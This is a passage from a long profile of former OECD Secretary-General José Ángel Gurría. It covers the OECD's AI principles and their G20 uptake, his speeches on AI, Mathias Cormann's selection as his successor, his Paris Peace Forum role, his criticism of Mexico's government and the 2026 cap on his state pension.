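- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
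- The organisations and people behind them should be accountable for how they work.

The five recommendations to governments are to invest in research, make data and computing power available, adapt their regulations, prepare workers and cooperate with other countries.

Gurría ran the staff who organised the experts' meetings and supported the committee, but he wrote none of the text and had no vote on it. He also promoted the work in public before governments had approved it. In late February, once the experts had agreed, he told an audience in Barcelona that he hoped governments would adopt guidelines by the middle of the year. The Recommendation gives the Secretary-General only one task, which is to help publicise it. He can claim credit for backing the project and promoting it to governments, though it's hard to say how much persuading they needed, since they had asked for the work and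 their own officials drafted the result.

### From the OECD to the G20

Gurría's access to the G20 probably mattered more. Six G20 countries had not signed the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The G20's trade and digital ministers met in Japan on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached a set of AI principles to their statement, describing them as non-binding and drawn from the OECD's Recommendation. In their declaration at the Osaka summit on 29 June, the G20 leaders said they "welcome" the principles, which is milder than "endorse" (G20, 2019).

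In *Setting course for a human-centred AI*, an editorial for the OECD's magazine, Gurría wrote that the G20 leaders had "endorsed" the principles, a stronger word than "welcomed", and mistakenly dated this to July. At the summit, he told them they were affirming that AI should respect "ethical and democratic values", according to the OECD Observer (2019). The G20 version kept the OECD's language on human rights and democratic values, so the leaders of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia welcomed that language too. This support was broad, but it also suggests that some governments thought they were giving up little.

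The OECD then launched a new network of experts and the AI Policy Observatory, a website that Gurría had announced in Barcelona, on 27 February 2020. The website's main feature is a database of national AI strategies and policies, which governments can update and compare. In June 2020 the OECD also became host to the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that wanted to link policy with technical research. In a press release reprinted by Explore AI Ethics (2020), Gurría welcomed it and said AI could play a "catalysing role" in the response to Covid-19 if people developed and used it with trust, transparency and accountability.

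### Do voluntary principles matter?

Like every OECD Recommendation, the principles are voluntary. The OECD (2019) responded to this obvious objection in the press release announcing them, where it argued that its privacy guidelines are not binding either but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The OECD first adopted those guidelines in 1980, and trade agreements now also refer to them.

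The precedent is good, but the AI principles are harder to turn into law. The privacy guidelines limit what organisations may collect and what they may do with it. Much of the AI text is looser. In the current version, developers should explain an AI system's output "where feasible and useful", and their systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken either rule. Dixon, who thought the text was strong, wrote in March 2019 that only time would show whether it would match the influence of the privacy guidelines.

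The OECD's AI principles have so far had their clearest influence on definitions. A law on AI has to define which software it covers, and both the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the Council of Europe's convention on AI do so in words very close to the OECD's. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe describes it as the first international treaty of its kind. Unlike the OECD's principles, it binds the countries that ratify it. A shared definition makes it easier for companies to work under several countries' laws, but it doesn't determine how strict those laws are. The wording that the EU and the Council of Europe borrowed dates from November 2023, more than two years after Gurría left office, although it builds on the definition of 2019.

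Ministers revised the rest of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They added passages on disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. By then the principles had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to the OECD (2024).

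That version is still current in 2026. An OECD review in 2024 found that governments were carrying out the Recommendation and that it gave them a "significant and useful international reference". The committee responsible for the text conducted the review, so its findings are not independent evidence. The next review is due by 2029.

### Gurría's own views

Gurría's fullest statement on AI before the adoption was his speech at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 25 February 2019. He built it around the slogan "Less artificial and more intelligent!", by which he meant that technology should serve human well-being. Gurría (2019) said that AI was already helping people make better predictions and decisions, "be it a shop-floor manager or a doctor in the operating room". He said it worked best alongside people with the right skills. He also presented it as a business opportunity, saying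 that yearly equity investment in AI start-ups had grown twentyfold since 2011 and reached $16 billion in 2017.

He then turned to jobs, saying that 14 per cent of those in OECD countries were at high risk of automation and a further 32 per cent could change significantly over the next 10 to 20 years. "This is half the labour force!" he added. The total is close to half, but the OECD researchers behind the estimate expected most jobs in the second group to change rather than disappear. They put the probability that machines could do a job above 70 per cent for the first group and between 50 and 70 per cent for the second. They were estimating what was technically possible, not what employers would choose to do. Gurría had put it more carefully two weeks earlier in Dubai. The World Government Summit's *133 million new jobs may emerge in shake-up between humans and machines* (2019) reports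 him saying that technology would displace or affect up to half of people in OECD countries. He also asked there how governments would give those workers the skills to benefit.

In the Barcelona speech, Gurría also listed privacy, security, "the safety of autonomous systems" and bias as risks, and spent the most time on bias. An AI system trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices in them, and he warned of "automatised discrimination" in hiring, lending and criminal justice. When ministers adopted the principles in May, he said more generally that AI was "fuelling anxieties and ethical concerns" and that governments had to ensure its design respected their laws and values.

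In his foreword to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, published that year, Gurría added concerns that AI might worsen inequality, climate change, the digital divide and market concentration, meaning the dominance of a few large companies. He didn't mention market concentration in the Barcelona speech or the later editorial, which is a little surprising given how much time he was spending on the taxation of big technology companies. He also argued in the foreword that no country could deal with all this alone and that governments needed to make their laws and standards compatible.

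On 9 September 2019 Gurría gave a lecture on AI and sustainable development, hosted by London Business School. The editorial in the OECD's magazine is adapted from it. He set out three priorities: using AI to raise productivity and advance science, preparing workers and schoolchildren, and using AI to help the environment, for example by cutting industrial waste. He did not expect the gains to come automatically. He noted that only 11 per cent of small firms analysed large data sets, so many were a long way from using AI.

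To argue that AI could speed up research, Gurría said that a robot called Adam, built in Wales, had found a compound that works against malaria. Adam's discoveries were actually about yeast genes, and a later machine called Eve did the malaria research. The mistake doesn't affect his argument.

Gurría's main point in the lecture was that AI's benefits depend on trust, which he called the "critical ingredient". London Business School's *AI* quotes him as saying that building trust required AI that "fosters sustainable development and inclusive human progress". According to the Recommendation, people and companies will be slow to adopt systems they expect to discriminate, leak their data or fail, so safeguards help AI spread and bring economic benefits.

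This was a shrewd argument to put to governments, because those that mainly wanted growth and those that mainly wanted protection could sign the same text for different reasons. But it depends on people refusing to use what they don't trust, and they often use it anyway because it is convenient or because an employer or a public office gives them no choice. A company can also win trust through advertising without making its product safer. In such cases, safeguards have to be justified by the harm they prevent, whether or not they help AI to spread.

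### Loss of control

None of these texts mentions that people might lose control of advanced AI or that it might cause a catastrophe. Gurría is not known to have commented publicly on either subject, before or after he left the OECD. The closest he came was his brief reference to the safety of autonomous systems, a phrase that in 2019 usually brought to mind self-driving cars and industrial robots.

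Others were already discussing the most serious risks of AI. The OECD's *Future of Work* (2017) page about its Paris conference opens with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI would be "either the best or worst thing" for humanity, before turning to privacy, governance and jobs. OpenAI and DeepMind, which both sent people to the expert group, had researchers working on how to keep advanced systems under human control. Gurría's speeches did not warn of these risks, but that was ordinary for an economic official at the time, and he was promoting a text on which 42 governments had to agree. The clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems came three years after he left.

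### Since 2021

Gurría has said much less about AI since leaving office. The Paris Peace Forum, of which he became president, has run AI projects, but these reflect the organisation's priorities and not necessarily his own opinions.

Gurría discussed AI in Istanbul in November 2026, in an interview that Anadolu Ajansı published in Turkish as *Eski OECD Genel Sekreteri Gurria*. The interviewer asked how heavily indebted governments could cope with the growing demand for investment in AI. Gurría answered that tight budgets would not hold the technology back. He said that AI, like globalisation, would keep advancing, although governments could reshape it or try to stop it. He stressed the importance of regulation but proposed no particular rules, and argued that growth policies now had to make heavy use of AI.

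In 2019 Gurría presented public trust as the condition for AI's success, but he now treats AI's spread as certain and adaptation as compulsory. He seems to intend his comparison of AI with globalisation to be reassuring, yet in the same interview he named fragmentation, in trade and beyond it, as the biggest danger to the world economy. If governments can break up an integrated world economy, then globalisation is not as unstoppable as he says, and AI may not be either.

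## How did Mathias Cormann succeed him, and what has Gurría done since?

The search for Gurría's successor began in August 2020. According to an OECD statement (2020), Gurría hoped governments would look for someone to "preserve and further advance the mission, the vision, and the ambition" of the previous fourteen years. They chose Mathias Cormann, a conservative former finance minister of Australia whose government had abolished the kind of carbon price that Gurría kept recommending.

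### How the members choose

The members agreed on the current procedure in 2016, and the OECD's *Selection process* describes how it worked in 2020–21. Governments nominate candidates, and the members' ambassadors interview each one. One ambassador, known as the dean, then asks every member in private whom it could support. The dean reports back after each round, and the field narrows until one candidate remains whom all the members will accept, so the Council's final decision is a formality.

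A secret ballot settled the final round between Gurría and Belka in 2005. Under the newer rules, the dean judges how much support each candidate has from members' confidential answers, which gives the dean considerable influence. The dean in 2020 was the British ambassador, Christopher Sharrock. Eurasia Review's *Fears About 'Foregone Conclusion' In OECD Race With UK Pushing Australian Candidate* reported concern that Britain was promoting Cormann while its ambassador ran the process.

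Ten governments had nominated candidates by the deadline of 1 November, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Sweden put forward Cecilia Malmström, until recently the European Union's trade commissioner. Estonia nominated its president, Kersti Kaljulaid, and Canada its former finance minister Bill Morneau. Denmark chose Ulrik Knudsen, one of Gurría's deputies at the OECD. The others were Anna Diamantopoulou of Greece, Vladimír Dlouhý of the Czech Republic, Philipp Hildebrand of Switzerland, Michał Kurtyka of Poland and Chris Liddell, an aide to President Trump.

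The ambassadors interviewed all ten candidates by video in December. Dlouhý and Kurtyka withdrew on 13 January 2021. Liddell also withdrew that month, after rioters stormed the US Capitol and with Joe Biden about to become president. By early March the choice was between Cormann and Malmström.

Malmström had long looked like the favourite. Most OECD members are European, but Treasury & Risk's *Trump Seeks to Make Aide OECD Secretary General* (2020) pointed out that no European had led the organisation for more than two decades and that no woman ever had. People familiar with the talks told China Daily (2021) that the members were evenly split on the evening of Thursday 11 March. Sharrock polled them the next day and announced that Cormann had the most support. The Council appointed him on 15 March.

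The finish was so close that the result was probably not settled in advance, and even a little influence from the dean could have decided it. The consultations were confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether that happened.

The most detailed explanation of the result is *The OECD Selects Mathias Cormann as Next Secretary-General* (2021), by Daniel Runde and Christine Li of CSIS, a Washington think tank. They think Australia tried harder. Prime Minister Scott Morrison lobbied Biden and other leaders, and nine foreign ministry officials worked on the campaign. Sweden's government was less enthusiastic about Malmström, who belonged to a party outside the governing coalition. Cormann was also the only candidate from outside Europe and North America, and several members wanted to show support for Australia while China was restricting trade with it. He took a softer line than Malmström on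 taxing digital companies, a sensitive subject in Washington.

Runde and Li add that people expected Malmström to be a prominent leader involved in policy, as Gurría had been, and Cormann to defer more to the members. If that affected the outcome, the members were partly reacting against Gurría's way of doing the job. But Runde and Li admit it is hard to say what put Cormann ahead, and their reasons are informed guesses.

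Cormann took office on 1 June 2021 as the sixth Secretary-General and the first from the Asia-Pacific region. Gurría took part in the handover ceremony at the OECD's headquarters in Paris during the annual meeting of ministers.

### The objection to Cormann

On 4 March, days before the decision, 29 campaigners, academics and heads of charities wrote to Sharrock asking the members to reject Cormann because of his record on climate change. The signatories of Greenpeace's *Letter to Ambassador Christopher Sharrock, Chair of the Selection Committee* (2021) included Jennifer Morgan, who led Greenpeace International, and Sharan Burrow, the Australian head of the International Trade Union Confederation.

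Their main complaint was that Cormann had been a senior member of the government that scrapped Australia's carbon price in July 2014, and had called the scheme "an act of economic self-harm". In 2017 he had also criticised commercial banks for restricting loans to coal. The letter's claim that Australia subsidised fossil fuels by about $29 billion a year was weaker evidence against him, because the figure came from an IMF measure that counts pollution damage not included in fuel prices. Most of that sum was not money he had paid out as finance minister.

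The most awkward evidence came from only a year earlier, when Cormann described a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 as "reckless and irresponsible", according to *NGOs slam OECD candidate's 'terrible' climate record*, an AFP report (Galey, 2021). Cormann answered that effective action on climate change needed "an ambitious, globally coordinated approach". He promised that as Secretary-General he would help countries reach net zero by 2050, with policies that kept energy affordable. The New Daily (2021) reported that he also maintained his view had not changed since his first speech in the Australian Senate in 2007.

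Cormann's claim to consistency is only partly convincing. Someone who believes in global coordination can reasonably oppose a carbon price in only one country, since factories may move elsewhere and keep polluting. His promise to work for net zero by 2050 is much harder to reconcile with his earlier description of that target. He had changed his position, and he had a strong reason to, because many of the governments whose support he needed had already adopted the target.

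### What Cormann kept and changed

Cormann has kept the OECD's commitment to net zero. In May 2021, Gurría's last month in office, the OECD set up a programme to track countries' climate policies, and Cormann continued it. In an OECD foreword, he described the organisation as "fully committed" to coordinated action towards net zero.

However, Cormann puts less emphasis on carbon pricing than Gurría did. At the G7 summit in June 2021, he stressed that national efforts must reduce the world's emissions and "not just shift emissions from one area to other parts of the world" (Cormann, 2021, *Remarks by Mathias Cormann*). In 2023 the OECD started a forum that compares the effects of carbon prices with those of regulations and subsidies. This suits countries that have no national carbon price, such as the United States, and puts less pressure on them to introduce one.

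Cormann has gone further than Gurría could on enlargement. In January 2022 the members opened talks with six countries, including Brazil, which in 2006 Gurría had wanted among the early entrants. Indonesia and Thailand began talks in 2024. In September 2026 Cormann met President Yamandú Orsi of Uruguay, whose finance minister proposed discussing the "benefits" and "costs" of joining, according to la diaria's *Orsi se reunió con el secretario general de la OCDE, Mathias Cormann* (2026).

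The OECD has slightly changed the standard paragraph it uses to describe itself. When it announced Cormann's appointment, the OECD (2021) said that it promoted policies to improve people's economic and social well-being. By 2025 the paragraph began with policies "to preserve individual liberty". The phrase fits Cormann's politics, but it also echoes the OECD's founding convention of 1960.

In July 2025 the members agreed by consensus to give Cormann a second term, which the OECD (2025) described as his final one. The five-year term began on 1 June 2026, and by its end he will have served ten years, compared with Gurría's fifteen.

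### The Paris Peace Forum and the world order

Gurría's main international post after the OECD was president of the Paris Peace Forum, starting with its 2023 edition. President Emmanuel Macron launched the Forum in 2018, and its annual meeting brings together governments, companies, foundations and campaign groups.

The French diplomat Philippe Etienne succeeded Gurría as president of the Paris Peace Forum in April 2026, after a unanimous vote by its executive council. The council's nine member organisations include the French foreign ministry, the European Commission, Microsoft and Open Society Foundations. Under Etienne, the Forum will deal with geopolitical conflicts "more head-on", according to the Paris Peace Forum (2026). It had already moved in that direction under Gurría, with a dialogue in June 2025 between Israeli and Palestinian civil society groups in support of a two-state solution.

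Gurría remains worried about the international order but thinks it can recover. He explained why in Grupo de Diarios América's *El orden multilateral puede en semanas estar recuperando su vigor*, an interview with the Uruguayan newspaper El País published on 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections. He described a world turned upside down by a serious crisis of leadership. He said ageing populations were straining public finances in Europe while Trump pressed governments there to spend more on defence, and that those governments were cutting development aid to pay for it.

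Gurría was especially critical of Trump's tariffs, which he thought depended on the president's moods, with Trump imposing them when he got angry with a country and lowering them when he calmed down. He said the tariffs were pushing up prices and punished America's friends as well as its enemies. He also objected to a recent deal over fuel between Trump and Vladimir Putin, arguing that it gave Russia foreign currency for its war in Ukraine.

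Gurría expected Trump to lose control of Congress and to have to negotiate for the first time, instead of governing by executive order. He thought this might let multilateral cooperation recover within weeks. He was right about the election, in which Democrats won both houses. The rest of his forecast looks optimistic, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027 and Trump can veto its bills. An American president can also ignore a summit or walk out of negotiations without Congress's permission, as the United States did from the UN tax talks in 2025.

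In the same interview, Gurría warned that the OECD was in severe difficulty because members had reduced their contributions. He was more optimistic about its expansion, expecting Argentina, Brazil and Peru to join soon. He argued that this would make it easier for members to accept Uruguay, which he considered well run and deserving of a place.

### Opposition in Mexico

In Mexico, Gurría has become a prominent critic of the movement that has governed since 2018. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose party had attacked Gurría over the bank rescue twenty years earlier, was president until 2024, when Claudia Sheinbaum succeeded him. Both presidents call their programme the Fourth Transformation, ranking it with independence, the liberal reforms of the nineteenth century and the revolution of 1910.

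Gurría now criticizes both governments mainly over the courts and elections. Pulso San Luis' *Fustiga Gurría Treviño a los sexenios de la 4T* (2026) reports a speech he gave that August at a trade fair in San Luis Potosí. He warned that a proposed electoral reform would be the last nail in the coffin of Mexican democracy if the deputies approved it. He also attacked the judicial reform to have voters elect judges, which López Obrador pushed through in his last weeks in office. Gurría argued that it had damaged confidence in the rule of law and would drive investors away.

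Third, he criticized a change to the *amparo*, the court order that protects people in Mexico from unconstitutional acts by the authorities. Judges could previously extend that protection to everyone in the same position, but Gurría complained that each person now had to go through the procedure separately. This matters because a government can more easily tolerate a few successful lawsuits than a ruling that stops a policy altogether.

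López Obrador and Sheinbaum defended electing judges as a way to clean up courts they considered corrupt and remote from ordinary people. But only about 13 per cent of voters took part in the first judicial elections, in June 2025, which is a weak basis for claiming that the judges now answer to the public. Supporters of the reform can fairly point out that the old system was not free of politics either, since President Zedillo replaced the entire Supreme Court within weeks of taking office, when Gurría was in his cabinet. Zedillo's judges did not, however, have to campaign for votes.

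Gurría overstated his case in places. He described alleged links between drug traffickers, elections and state governors as unique to Mexico, but the Cali cartel helped fund Ernesto Samper's winning presidential campaign in Colombia in 1994. The economic damage is also hard to separate from other causes. Gurría himself mentioned the tariffs hurting American and German carmakers, and those would discourage investment in Mexico whatever happened to its courts.

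### The pension

On 20 February 2026 Sheinbaum told a press conference that Gurría received a state pension of 120,000 pesos a month, about $7,000, as a former official of Nafin. She said she could name him because his case was already public, according to Mexican press reports collected in Ground News' *Sheinbaum Exhibits Pension of José Ángel gurría*. She called it an abuse that former officials still drew such large pensions for having once been directors, but she did not accuse Gurría of obtaining his illegally.

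Critics had objected to the same pension long before. Gurría led Nafin only briefly, but he had already had a long career in public finance, so whether the pension was excessive depends partly on how much of that service it was meant to reward.

Gurría's pension was high by Mexican standards but ordinary among those Sheinbaum wanted to cut. The columnist Fuentes Vivar cites official figures showing that 94,333 pensioners of state companies and development banks received about 96.3 billion pesos a year, an average of some 85,000 pesos a month each. El Cronista reported that 9,457 people at the former state electricity company Luz y Fuerza del Centro received between 100,000 and a million pesos a month. In March the government's anti-corruption ministry published a list of recipients, citing the transparency law, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Anti-Corruption Secretariat publishes list of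 former public servants receiving million-dollar pensions* (2026). Gurría, a well-known opponent, had been a convenient example for Sheinbaum weeks earlier, but she plainly did not design the reform around him.

Congress approved a constitutional amendment, effective 11 April 2026, that limits these pensions to half of the president's pay, or about 70,000 pesos a month. The *Decreto por el que se reforma y adiciona el artículo 127* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2026) covers non-union staff of state companies and development banks, and applies to pensions already being paid. It exempts the armed forces and pensions built from voluntary savings in individual accounts or from union contributions. Unless Gurría's pension is exempt, it should have fallen by about 50,000 pesos a month, or roughly two-fifths.

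El Cronista's *Oficial se terminan las pensiones dobles en todo el país* explains that the cut to existing pensions is the most disputed part of the reform. Article 14 of the constitution forbids applying a law retroactively to anyone's disadvantage. The government has an advantage because the cap is itself part of the constitution, and since October 2024 Mexicans have been unable to use the *amparo* to challenge a constitutional amendment.
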